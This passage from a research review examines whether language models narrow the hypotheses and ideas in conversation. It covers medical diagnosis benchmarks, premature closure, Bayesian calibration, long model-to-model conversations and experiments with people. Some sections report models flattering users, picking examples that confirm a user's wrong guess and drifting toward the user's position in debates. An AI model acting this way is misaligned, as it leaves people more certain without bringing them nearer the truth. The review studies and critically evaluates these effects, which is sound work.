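| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| Med42-8B | 72.5% | 38.7% | 48.9% | 62.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.5% | 31.1% | 29.4% | 39.0% |

Fang and colleagues emphasise that accuracy recovers when the question comes last. Across all models and sets of cases, answers to a question at the end were about 20 points more accurate than first answers to a question at the beginning. But most first answers were based on less evidence, so they would be less accurate even if committing early did no harm. Comparing the last two columns is a better test of whether an early answer fixes the later one, because in both the model has seen the whole case. GPT-5-mini's accuracy barely fell when it answered early. The two Med42 models and OLMo-2-7B ended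 up 10 to 14 points less accurate, so early answers do seem to fix later ones in weaker models.

The stronger models recovered by revising wrong first answers. GPT-5-mini went from a wrong first answer to the right final one in 20.0% of these cases and from right to wrong in 1.7%, so it corrected about 85% of its wrong first answers. For commercial models, Fang and colleagues report up to 10.6 times as many corrections as changes from right to wrong. Some small models made more changes from right to wrong than corrections. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rates were 16.0% and 9.6%. A high ratio of corrections is partly to be expected from any model that uses new evidence, since that evidence usually favours the right answer. Still, corrections on this scale are hard to reconcile with the idea that an early commitment is irreversible.

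Conversation length made little difference either. When the same facts were spread over 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns and the question came at the end, accuracy on the largest set stayed between 93.8% and 96.5%.

The researchers also varied when laboratory results appeared in 249 ten-turn cases. When the results came at turn 2, GPT-5-mini first answered at that turn in 75.0% of cases. When they came at turn 5, it did so in 13.9%. Striking evidence can therefore lead a model to commit to an answer despite instructions to wait. The researchers advise holding such results back to prevent accuracy from dropping by up to 23.3%, but the timing of the results alone had a much smaller effect. GPT-5-mini's first answers were right in 77% to 78% of cases whenever the results appeared, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse when they came late.

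The contrast with *CLIMB* probably comes from how the evidence arrives. In MINT, the model receives the decisive finding whichever answer it favors, it can see all the possible answers throughout, and the instructions let it change its answer at every turn. A doctor in *CLIMB* hears about a second illness only if she asks the right question. If the shop owner from the earlier example pasted the dates of the roadworks into the chat, a good model might well reconsider its explanation for the falling sales. The risk that it won't is greater if the dates come up only when it asks for them.

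### Alternatives in cancer cases

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) scored each model's list of alternative diagnoses separately from its diagnosis. They tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, from the first visit to the choice of long-term treatment. In every round, the model could request one piece of information per turn before it gave a diagnosis, other possible diagnoses and a treatment plan.

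On average, the models scored 66.6% for diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment and 43.6% for alternative diagnoses, and all 32 models scored lowest on the alternatives. A model can evidently find a likely illness without being good at listing the alternatives. Braitsch and colleagues caution that the alternatives are the most subjective part to score, because experts agree less about which ones belong on the list. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini scored the answers by majority vote, so some of the gap may reflect strict or unreliable scoring. A low score for alternatives also doesn't show whether the models had considered more of them earlier.

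The models searched less towards the end, obtaining 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, which often left genetic results unread. By the third round, 34.4% of the diagnoses that were initially wrong or only partly right had become fully right, while 50.8% of those initially right had got worse. The standard for a right diagnosis rose from round to round, which may explain why this looks like the reverse of the MINT result. In one case, models correctly updated their diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia but received only partial credit because they did not specify the exact subtype. Completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% to 11.6%. Most of the decline therefore came from models failing to become more specific, which can happen without dropping a correct alternative.

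### How much narrowing the evidence justifies

None of these medical tests gives the exact probability that a model should assign to each illness. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, used simpler problems in which Bayes' rule provides it. In one, a model saw up to 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next flip. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is

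(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips)

After 15 heads in 20 flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is 16/22, or about 73%, which gives an effective number of 1.8 outcomes. A model that gave heads 95% would have reduced the effective number to 1.2 without justification. The smaller models in the test often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100%.

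In another problem, the models had to work out which of four types of film viewer had given a series of ratings. As up to 50 ratings came in, the larger models gave the right type more probability, but less than Bayes' rule would justify. Part of this caution was reasonable, since the models were given only each type's average ratings and the exact calculation used more detail. The same models can therefore narrow the hypotheses too much on one problem and too little on another.

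Samanta and colleagues also compared how models judged the urgency of a patient's symptoms when given a plain series of facts and when chatting with a simulated patient who reported those facts accurately. After the chat, five of the seven models assigned 5 to 17 points less probability to the correct level of urgency, while the two largest showed no clear difference. In a similar test about personal conflicts, chatting with one of the people involved made the models less likely to judge that person at fault. In the larger models, the bias was strongest early on and shrank as more facts arrived, rather than growing with each turn. All seven were older open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so today's models may behave differently.

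### Answering too soon without a conversation

A model may commit early in a conversation simply because it commits early in any setting. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the right answer from 495 multiple-choice medical questions and allowed the models to decline to answer. Even with no earlier turns to anchor them, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 picked a wrong answer about 70% of the time on average.

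The same problem appeared with open-ended health questions. When a question lacked important details but did not sound dangerous, the models gave specific guidance too soon in 73% to 96% of cases, compared with 5% to 36% when an incomplete question sounded urgent. Handler and colleagues suggest that models detect signs of danger more readily than missing information. A prompt that encouraged caution reduced the problem but did not remove it. *CLIMB* cites a 2005 study by Graber and colleagues that found the same problem in doctors. Premature closure was the most common reasoning error behind their wrong diagnoses in internal medicine.

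This could explain many of the early answers in MINT, especially those of Med42-70B, which answered before the case had begun. It also fits a comparison in *CLIMB* between consultations and complete records. With the complete record, six models found an average of 89% of illnesses in patients with one and 55% in patients with four. In consultations, these averages fell to 70% and 32%. The models had trouble with multiple illnesses even without a conversation, and questioning the patient lowered the results by a similar amount in both cases. The researchers ran these models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results may understate what they can do.

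As a fresh-start control in the respiratory experiment, the researchers also gave a new copy of GPT-5.6 a plain list of the answers that the first copy had collected. If the conversation had distorted the first copy's reading of the evidence, the new copy should have done better. It did slightly worse, by 3 to 4 points. In this experiment, the evidence that the first copy failed to collect during the conversation limited its diagnosis. But the consultations consisted only of menu choices and answers, without the long replies and early theories that a chatbot usually adds to its own context.

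## Language models in long conversation with each other

When two language models talk to each other, each reply becomes part of the context for the next. No person supplies a new fact, changes the subject or gets bored. If the conversation narrows, the models must have narrowed it themselves, because no outside information came in that could justify it. Researchers can also run these conversations for much longer than most people would tolerate. The results apply only partly to ordinary chats, where a user keeps adding material that the model did not write.

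In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) set up a very simple conversation between two models. Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B started from a single sentence and took turns continuing each other's text, for 25 turns each. Of 50 conversations, 35 got stuck in a loop. One began with a remark about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops and ended in a string of sentences such as "I like to go to the local pharmacy."

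The set-up made loops more likely. Both models were older base models, which continue a text instead of answering it, and each could write at most 50 tokens at a time. Each also received only the other's latest message, so if that message was a few repetitive sentences, the model had no other text to continue. A growing conversation history can't have caused these loops, because neither model had one.

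### A thousand rounds without a topic

Kong and colleagues had three copies of the same model talk to each other, speaking in random order. Each copy saw the most recent messages and some older ones retrieved from a database. The copies had no task or topic, and the prompt told them that they existed in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could do whatever they wanted. The researchers tested two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and three older ones, Phi-4, GPT-4-mini and DeepSeek-V3. They ran each model three times for 1,000 rounds, which produced only 15 runs but about 104,000 messages.

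The models' vocabulary kept growing. After 500 rounds, they had used an average of 3,572 different words, slightly more than the 3,382 expected if the words had been drawn at random with the same frequencies. In the last 200 rounds, new words appeared about twice as often as expected by chance. The meaning of the text changed much less. Text from the last 500 rounds had an average cosine distance of only 0.192 from the first ten rounds. This distance rose early and then levelled off, with no significant trend in the second half of the conversation.

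Distance from the opening does not measure breadth, so Kong and colleagues also compared how varied short snippets were in the first and last thirds of each run. The normalised Vendi Score fell from 0.716 to 0.696, a drop of 0.020 (interval 0.003 to 0.038). In a sample of ten snippets, this is equivalent to going from about 7.2 distinct snippets to 7.0.

Their count of topics fell much more, by 31% compared with 3% for the Vendi Score. The effective number of topics in a ten-round stretch dropped from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. The snippets may have been too short to show a change of subject, while the topic model only counts words. Both measures suggest some narrowing, but its size is uncertain.

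The narrowing also seems to occur early and then level off rather than continue through all thousand rounds. Kong and colleagues report that their measures of meaning, including the Vendi Score, generally stabilised after initial changes. They also used the first 50 rounds to predict where each model's distance from the opening would settle. The average error was 0.060, about as large as the ordinary variation between runs, so the result gives little support to the idea that the opening determines the rest.

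It is hard to say what the models lost, because they had no question to answer and so no competing explanations to drop. All three Phi-4 runs moved between two subjects: clarifying a task that nobody had set, and collecting feedback and planning improvements. A group of people given the same instructions might also have little to say after a while.

### The comparison with Reddit

Kong and colleagues also compared four models with people on the Reddit forum AskReddit, using the same six questions. They divided each discussion into ten sections of 20 passages, each 100 tokens long. The passages in a Reddit section were as varied as 11.2 completely different passages, while those in a section from the models were as varied as 5.0 (normalised scores of 0.562 and 0.249).

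Between the first three sections and the last three, the models' average score fell by only 0.015, about a twentieth of the gap, while the Reddit score rose by 0.025. The drop of 0.020 in the conversations without a topic isn't directly comparable because it comes from shorter snippets. Nearly all of the gap was therefore present from the start. These results are much stronger evidence that conversations begin narrow than that they keep getting narrower.

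However, a Reddit thread is an unusual standard for a conversation. Many people on AskReddit answer the question without responding to one another, so a thread is partly a collection of separate first answers. Adjusting for the number of contributors removes only part of the gap, and no adjustment can show how three people would sound after talking to each other for just as long.

Another comparison was between 2,000 Reddit threads and the models' conversations without a topic. The models started out much closer to their opening message than the Reddit users did, but then moved away from it faster. At the second message, the average distance from the first was 0.690 on Reddit and 0.283 for the models. By message 92, it had grown to 0.748 on Reddit and 0.458 for the models.

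### Thirteen attempts to widen the conversation

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of change to the set-up, usually with three runs of 200 rounds for each model and version.

| Change | Models tested |
|---|---|
| More or less randomness in the choice of words (temperature) | four |
| Replies of up to 1,500 tokens instead of 200 | four |
| A method of choosing words that avoids earlier text | Llama 3-8B |
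| No long-term memory | GPT-4-mini |
| Memories selected for variety | four |
| Other prompts, including a ban on repetition and different personalities | four |
| Three different models in one conversation | GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 together |
| Models with fewer safety restrictions | Cydonia-24B and Noromaid-20B |
| Changing internal activity to reduce sycophancy | Llama 3-8B |
| Further training that rewards new content | Qwen-7B |
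| One, five or ten speakers instead of three | four (three for ten speakers) |
| Two other systems for running groups of models | five |
| Random interruptions every 30 rounds | GPT-4-mini |

Apart from the diversity training, which produced the gibberish described earlier, none of these changes significantly increased the distance from the opening or the distance between separate runs.

Temperature had the largest effect. Raising it from 0 to 2 made Phi-4's vocabulary 36 times as large but reduced its average distance from the opening from 0.15 to 0.02. At temperature 2, the models wrote fragments of words in several languages mixed with computer code. Medium temperatures generally produced the most movement, perhaps because a model has to stay coherent to develop a new idea over several messages.

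The change to Llama 3-8B's internal activity reduced its tendency to go along with others by 58%, but its conversations still levelled off as before. A single model that read only its own earlier text also showed the early rise in distance and the later slowdown. This pattern therefore doesn't seem to require flattery or an exchange between speakers, although the evidence on flattery comes from one small model.

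The many failures are less conclusive than they seem, because a moderate improvement could easily go undetected with three runs per version. When Kong and colleagues ran five of the models six times each, the standard error of the distance between runs averaged 0.033, half the 0.066 with three runs. In addition, five of the 13 changes were tested on only one model.

The main measures are a more serious problem, because they track how far a conversation moves from its opening instead of how wide a range of ideas it covers. One prompt gave the three speakers different roles in a discussion of research ideas: the first proposed new directions, the second criticised them, and the third had to keep neglected ideas in the discussion. If these roles had kept the same wide range of ideas under discussion throughout, the distance from the opening would have stayed close to zero, and the prompt would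 have appeared to fail.

The random interruptions are the closest equivalent to a person bringing in something new. They made the distances fluctuate but did not cause a lasting increase. However, a random interruption gives no reason to revise anything the models have said, unlike a relevant fact such as the date when the roadworks began outside the shoe shop.

### Copying from earlier text

Kong and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in how models write. A model chooses each word based on the text so far, then adds that word to the text. Its attention heads determine which earlier words influence the next one. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier place where the current words appeared and make whatever followed them there more likely to come next. If the shop owner's chatbot wrote "lower prices bring customers back" at turn 6, an induction head would make "bring customers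 back" more likely when "lower prices" comes up again at turn 30.

To look for this, the researchers ran transcripts through Llama 3-8B and examined 759 cases in which induction heads had retrieved an earlier sequence. On average, the model scored the old continuation 3.9 points higher than comparable alternatives on a logarithmic scale, making it about 50 times as likely. The old continuation was the model's top prediction in 61% of cases. Retrieval also became somewhat stronger as the conversations went on, though the evidence is modest (p = 0.038).

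This explanation is plausible, but narrowing could also cause the copying. A repetitive conversation gives the heads more to copy, whatever made it repetitive. A direct test would be to switch off these heads and check whether the conversation stays broader. The analysis covers only one small model, and newer or larger ones may behave differently.

As further evidence, Kong and colleagues point out that words rare early in a conversation tended to disappear later, while common ones survived. Some of this would happen in any text, because a word that appears once by chance may well not appear again.

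### Debates that end in agreement

The models' writing remained distinguishable throughout the thousand rounds. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of the five models had written a passage, and it stayed accurate to the end. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* studies differences between models in shorter conversations. In its main experiment, one model supported and the other opposed a position on each of 20 controversial topics, such as free college tuition, in debates of 20 turns. The prompt told each model that it believed its assigned view and gave it reasons for that view. Some debates were between two copies of the same model (self-play) and others between different models.

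After correcting for topic, the study finds that each model's debates with itself tended to end in that model's own region of the space of meanings. Similar regions appeared when the researchers removed the assigned positions or repeated selected debates. However, the main score for how well the regions are separated is misleading. It is the average squared distance between two models' endpoints divided by the spread of one model's endpoints, and the study treats any value above 1 as separation. This ratio can never be below 1, and two identical sets of endpoints would score 2. The study's scores were between 1.5 and 4.1. Another measure, which runs from −1 to 1, gave 0.07 for grouping by model and −0.03 for grouping by topic, so the regions seem to be real but overlap considerably.

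The regions shrank for only three of the eight models, whose final messages on different topics were closer together than their first messages. For the other five, the final messages were further apart. So a model can end conversations in a characteristic way without saying the same thing about every topic.

When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than the endpoints of their separate self-play debates. The figure ranged from −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash to 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Some convergence is expected here because the two models were replying to each other, while the self-play endpoints came from separate debates.

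Some models were influenced by their partners more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved on average only 27% of the way towards its partners' self-play endpoints, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way, though it debated only GPT-4o mini. Claude's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Claude asked whether they had really tested their consensus or were just reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight", and the conversation became more and more abstract. Neither model returned to the arguments they had dropped, although both had noticed that the debate was narrowing.

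After each turn, the models rated their agreement with statements about the topic. Gemini, GPT and Qwen moved towards the middle from both sides, although some GPT instances that started as opponents became supporters. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. In discussions without assigned positions, models settled at different levels of support but did not become steadily more extreme.

The arguments changed more consistently. GPT-OSS-20B estimated the share of each message devoted to different kinds of argument. The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

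| Model | New counter-evidence | Reframing the issue | Social or transitional talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.9% → 0.3% | 18.9% → 3.6% | 2.4% → 27.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.6% → 0.5% | 17.3% → 1.3% | 1.5% → 50.6% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 14.3% → 1.3% | 13.8% → 2.8% | 2.5% → 43.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 24.2% → 8.4% | 15.9% → 10.9% | 3.3% → 10.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 10.8% → 0.9% | 21.2% → 7.6% | 1.6% → 31.4% |
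| Qwen 3.5 | 18.7% → 0.8% | 20.9% → 9.1% | 1.3% → 22.8% |

The study's table does not show whether these figures cover self-play, debates between different models, or both. The surrounding text suggests self-play, but the averages differ slightly from the self-play figures elsewhere in the paper.

Either way, five of the six models almost stopped introducing facts against the other side, and Grok did so only about a third as often as before. The models also shifted the angle of the discussion less. No new information had settled the question, so these declines are better evidence of perspective collapse than a small distance from the opening. Still, comparing two points in time can't show whether the decline was steady. The debates also ran for 20 turns whether or not the models had finished, and in some late messages they only thanked each other. By the end of a debate about school uniforms,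 for example, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite were mostly praising each other's dedication.

A well-known example of such an ending, summarised in the study, comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4. In about 90% of conversations between two copies, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very few words.

In these debates, the words in each message became less varied, while consecutive messages by the same model did not become more similar in meaning. These findings seem to contradict the results of Kong and colleagues, but they used a running total of words, which can grow even if each new message is more repetitive than the last.

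The two studies also cover very different lengths. Ten rounds with three speakers produced an average of 69 messages, more than an entire 20-turn debate. If the conversations of Kong and colleagues lost their counter-arguments as quickly as these debates did, they would have lost them during the opening stretch that Kong and colleagues used as their baseline. Most people's chats with a model are closer in length to the debates than to a thousand rounds.

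### From open questions to either/or choices

Debates start with a fixed question, so they can't show which questions models would choose. In *When Models Choose the Question*, Hong and Yoon (2026) had groups of models read a chapter of *Nous*, a philosophical novel for children about an intelligent giraffe. Each model first proposed a question alone. After exchanging comments, each revised its question, and the group voted on which one to discuss. The researchers ran 576 of these forums, half with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and half with GPT-5.6 Luna.

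The share of either/or questions, which offer two explicit alternatives, rose by 45.4 percentage points between the first and second versions. They made up 69.1% of the winning questions overall, but slightly under half of those chosen by GPT. Voting did not add to the increase, so the questions narrowed while the models were discussing and rewriting them. In one forum, six of the seven original questions were what, why or how questions, and six of the seven revised ones gave the group two options to choose between.

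This is one of the few experiments that measure framings directly. In the shoe shop example, "Why did sales fall?" allows all five explanations, while "Is it the prices or the new competitor?" excludes three of them before anyone has looked at the evidence, so a later answer can be well reasoned and still miss the roadworks.

The design may have encouraged this result, however. Hong and Yoon gave all but one participant opposing characters, such as a coward and a reckless hero, and an either/or question is a natural compromise for a group divided in two. Children given the same chapter and roles might also settle on one. The process had only a few stages, so it shows that a discussion can narrow a question but not that further turns would narrow it more.

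The models also took much of their agenda from the book, even though they were free to choose the question. In 164 of the 192 forums analysed for this, the discussion drew more on passages that openly named a philosophical problem than on either characters' discussions or scenes left open to interpretation.

### Teams of models with a task

In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that groups of models can produce better ideas than groups of people. Teams of three or six worked on six problems, ranging from plastic waste to an imaginary disease that spreads when people say "sorry". The human teams had up to 12 minutes per problem and submitted one idea for each. GPT-4.1 rewrote all the ideas in the same style. Five people then rated 341 ideas from human teams and 4,541 from teams of models for novelty and usefulness, without knowing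 who had produced them.

The creativity score, which multiplies novelty by usefulness, averaged 0.297 for the models and 0.151 for people, a very large difference (1.5 standard deviations). Nearly all of the difference came from novelty, since the models' ideas and people's ideas were about equally useful.

The teams could have earned a high average score with a narrow range of ideas, because the raters judged each idea separately. If a hundred teams of models propose similar schemes for recycling plastic, each scheme can still seem more original than a typical human suggestion. Hu and colleagues removed identical and irrelevant ideas, but these made up only about 20 of the 4,740 generated, and near-duplicates could remain.

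The conversations also had a purpose, unlike those of Kong and colleagues, because the models were given a specific problem and told to find one idea that was both new and useful. Most of the procedures also included steps to follow. In the procedure that worked best for GPT-4.1, the team proposed a new idea in each cycle and compared it with the existing ones.

This structure mattered a great deal for GPT-4.1. Its teams scored 0.308 with that procedure but only about 0.22 in open discussion, the format most like the free conversations in the other studies. A single copy of GPT-4.1 working alone scored 0.253, so open discussion did not improve on a single model's ideas, while a rule that kept introducing new ideas did. The reasoning model o3 depended much less on the procedure, scoring 0.322 without any discussion and 0.343 with the same rule. Adding more speakers or giving the models different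 personalities did not improve GPT-4.1's creativity scores, much as these changes had failed to widen the conversations in Kong and colleagues' study.

Hu and colleagues also traced how the meaning shifted over each discussion. Among both people and models, wide-ranging discussions ended with more creative ideas than those that stayed close to one theme. In one successful conversation about plastic waste, GPT-4.1 went from financial incentives to blockchain, then to biotechnology and living organisms. In a much less successful one, it kept refining its first concept. This is a correlation, so a better idea may have broadened the discussion instead of resulting from its breadth. Still, it is a reason to care about narrowing even when the models' ideas are better than people's on average.

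## Experiments with people

People also stop considering alternatives when they talk to each other, and sometimes when they think alone. If someone's thinking narrows during a conversation with a chatbot, the chatbot may not be the cause. An experiment therefore needs a comparison, such as a discussion among people, a web search or a chatbot with different instructions.

### How groups of people narrow

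In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Each candidate's profile contained 16 facts. Candidate A had eight strengths, while B and C had four each. In 18 groups, every member read all the facts, and 83% of these groups chose A. In 38 other groups, the researchers divided the facts so that each member read about only two of A's strengths but all four of his weaknesses. Together, the four members still had every fact, and each knew that the others might have read different ones. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

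Discussion made the mistake more common. In 21 of the 38 groups, the facts that members received also made B look better than he was. The share of these students who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards. If we treat the three candidates' shares of support as probabilities, the effective number of candidates fell from 2.5 to 2.0. It fell further in the fully informed groups, from 2.4 to 1.7, as support for A rose from 67% to 85%. The larger drop was better justified, so the size of a drop doesn't show whether it was reasonable. These numbers describe how much the students' favourites differed, not how many candidates each student was still considering.

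Stasser and Titus attribute the result to which facts come up in discussion. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. Members also tend to mention facts that support their own favourite. Memory tests fit this account. After the discussion, students in the groups with divided facts remembered more of the winner's strengths, which most of them had read beforehand, but not significantly more of his weaknesses.

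In the other 17 groups, the way the facts were divided led some members to prefer B and others C. The researchers had expected this disagreement to bring out more information, but these groups chose A no more often. All seven groups that chose A despite the divided facts had at least two members who preferred him from the start.

A user and a chatbot also start with different information. The shop owner knows about the roadworks, but the model has no information about them. Unless she mentions them, either unprompted or in answer to a question about the street, the conversation will cover only information that both already had.

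Groups consider a narrower range of ideas even when they have no evidence to share. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment by Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith in which groups of four brainstormed over chat for 20 minutes. They produced fewer ideas, in fewer categories, than four people who worked alone and pooled their ideas afterwards. To test whether seeing other people's ideas caused this, Kohn and Smith also paired each participant with an accomplice who sent between 1 and 20 typical ideas. Participants who saw many of these ideas had about as many ideas overall, but in fewer categories, according to an account quoted in *Think Individually First, Then Brainstorm*, a blog post by the consultancy Mequoda.

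Some decline in the variety of ideas seems to happen in any long session. Medical Xpress' *'That was my idea'* (2010) reports that the number and variety of people's ideas naturally decline as they brainstorm, and that a break can slow this. Kohn's dissertation, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, reports mixed findings on breaks. A drop in variety during a conversation with a chatbot is therefore weak evidence against the chatbot unless people working without one keep up their variety for longer.

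### Certainty about a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their Bayesian model's prediction that examples chosen to fit a person's guess make the person more certain without bringing them closer to the truth. They recruited 557 people to play a guessing game with GPT-5.1. Everyone saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The chatbot supplied the sequences for the second and third rounds, so participants had seen only two of its choices when they gave their final rating.

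The researchers assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot. All the sequences in the random, confirming and contradicting versions obeyed the true rule.

| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sent random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sent sequences that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
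| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% | not stated |
| Sent sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ran the game without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The clearest difference, 23.6 percentage points (interval 13 to 34), is between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot. A random sequence will usually break a rule such as "the numbers rise by 2", whereas 8-10-12 fits it. The ordinary chatbot's results were statistically equivalent to those of the confirming version. Batista and Griffiths conclude from this that GPT-5.1 tends to choose fitting examples by default, though their conclusion is not based on a count of the sequences it sent.

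Contradicting people's guesses helped less clearly. With the contradicting version, 14.1% of people discovered the rule, compared with 8.4% with the confirming version, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The contradicting version did better than the ordinary chatbot on a one-sided test (p = 0.043), but the standard two-sided confidence interval just includes zero. The choice of examples may explain why contradiction did not do better. One example from the paper, 2-8-14, rules out "rises by 2" but still fits "rises in equal steps", which is also false. A random sequence can break both the equal steps and the rising order.

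The effect on confidence was much larger. Even among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming version and fell by 15.8 with the contradicting one. People who saw random sequences found the rule most often but also lost the most confidence, presumably because many of them gave up their first guess without finding a convincing replacement. The experiment measured certainty directly but breadth only indirectly, because a low confidence rating leaves room for other rules without showing how many the participant had in mind.

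Participants also dropped out more often in the random version, where 16.1% gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming version. If the people who left were mostly those who were stuck, the random version will look more successful than it was. The main result would probably hold, because even if a sixth of the group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the discovery rate would still be about 25%.

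A more important gap is that nobody played without a chatbot. In the original version of the game, which the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, participants made up their own sequences and overwhelmingly chose ones that fitted their guess, so people can evidently mislead themselves in the same way. The experiment shows that people did worse with an ordinary chatbot than with random examples, but it does not show whether they would have done better alone.

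The version that praised participants used a method from Rathje and colleagues (2025), who found that short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. In the guessing game, praise alone did not produce the lowest discovery rate. This fits the idea that the choice of evidence matters more than the tone, although Batista and Griffiths did not test this difference.

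### Changes of opinion during a debate

Three rounds are too few to show whether people keep narrowing or settle early. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) followed longer conversations message by message. They had 266 people each consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some read a fixed statement against their own view. The others debated GPT-4o, which argued against them, for at least ten minutes and five messages. In one version of the debate, the model had information about the participant's background and opinions.

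GPT-4.1 compared each message with the same speaker's previous one and labelled it as agreeing more with the proposal, agreeing less, or unchanged. Its labels matched human judgment about 90% of the time. Both people and the model changed position less often as the debates went on. In a linear fit, the decline is 1.6 percentage points per turn for people and 1.1 for the model. Both rarely changed position from turn 21 onwards, and the longest conversation reached turn 25.

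The labels record only whether an opinion changed, so this pattern isn't necessarily a steady loss of breadth. If the shop owner said at every turn that prices were probably to blame, the labels would show no change of opinion, even if she also brought up the roadworks, the weather and the new competitor.

Opinions should also settle when people reason well, because each new fact adds less to what they already know. For the biased coin described earlier, one more head raises the probability of heads by 7 points after two heads in four flips, but by only about 1 point after 20 heads in 40 flips. A debate about community service has no such formula, but someone who has heard the main arguments by turn 20 has less reason to change her mind then than she did at turn 2.

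The late turns also come from few people. Jiang and colleagues checked the labels on a random sample of 25 conversations, which contained 216 of the model's turns, or about nine per conversation. Only an unusually long debate would reach turn 21. Participants chose how long to continue after the minimum, and those who went on may have been the most stubborn from the start, so survivorship bias could explain part of the decline.

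The debates also narrowed in a different way, as the two sides' positions moved closer together. On a five-point scale, the ordinary chatbot's position was on average 3.46 points from the participant's at the start and 1.71 at the end. The model moved more than the person in 44 of these 84 debates, and the person moved more in 22. People's ratings shifted by an average of 0.87 points, hardly more than the 0.75 among those who had only read a statement. The model shifted by 1.19 points, or 1.48 if it had information about the participant.

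When a model stops opposing the user, the conversation loses a point of view even if the user's own opinion stays the same. Participants noticed that the model's position was moving closer to theirs, but they greatly underestimated the change. However, the researchers had told the model that it could change its position if the user made compelling points, so some of the movement came from that instruction. A model that starts at one end of the scale and moves by 1.19 points also remains on its own side of the question. It may have conceded some arguments and kept others, which a rating of its overall position cannot show.

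Some of the model's questions seemed to prompt people to reconsider. Among the 73 participants whose opinion had changed by the end, a shift followed 83% of the messages in which the model asked about particular organisations or sources, compared with 45% of the more common messages in which it asked about the participant's views. Both percentages would probably be lower if the analysis had included people whose opinion stayed the same.

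### Ideas and arguments after using a chatbot

What the chatbot does with a person's idea may also affect how varied people's ideas become. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared several ways of working with GPT-4.1. Their 486 participants had to find a new use for parts of a car, such as its cameras or speakers. One group had no AI and another used an ordinary chatbot. The other three groups first wrote down an idea of their own, and the model then helped in one of three ways:

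- **Questions:** it used analogies and technical facts to prompt alternative ideas, then asked questions about the one the participant chose.
- **Suggestions:** it offered three alternative ideas, then three ways to develop the result.
- **Rewriting:** it rewrote the idea once, and the participant could edit the new version.

The researchers measured the distance between each idea's embedding and the average embedding of the group's first ideas. This distance rose by 0.07 with questions, but fell by 0.03 with suggestions and by 0.09 with rewriting. They conclude that questions broadened the range of ideas and that the other two methods narrowed it.

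The data support a weaker conclusion, because the final ideas can differ from the first ones without differing more from each other. A conversation can likewise move away from its opening without becoming broader. The last column of this table shows how far the final ideas were from their average, which is a better measure of their range.

| Group | First ideas, from the average first idea | Final ideas, from the average first idea | Final ideas, from the average final idea |
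|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Suggestions | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Rewriting | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary chatbot | – | – | 0.38 |
| No AI | – | – | 0.34 |

With questions, the range of ideas hardly changed, from 0.37 to 0.38. Most of the reported increase came from ideas moving somewhere new. The rewriting group has a different problem, because its first ideas were already much further apart than the other groups' before the model did anything. Random assignment should have made the groups similar at this point, but only the rewriting group had to keep the first idea to ten words, and short texts tend to have embeddings further apart. The word limit may therefore have created a difference of 0.13, which is larger than the later fall of 0.09.

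Comparing only the final ideas avoids this problem. Ideas developed with questions were more varied than rewritten ones by 0.76 standard deviations, a fairly large difference, but no more varied than ideas from the ordinary chatbot. Maier and colleagues suggest that some of the ordinary chatbot's variety came from participants who did not keep to the task, so that group is not an ideal standard either.

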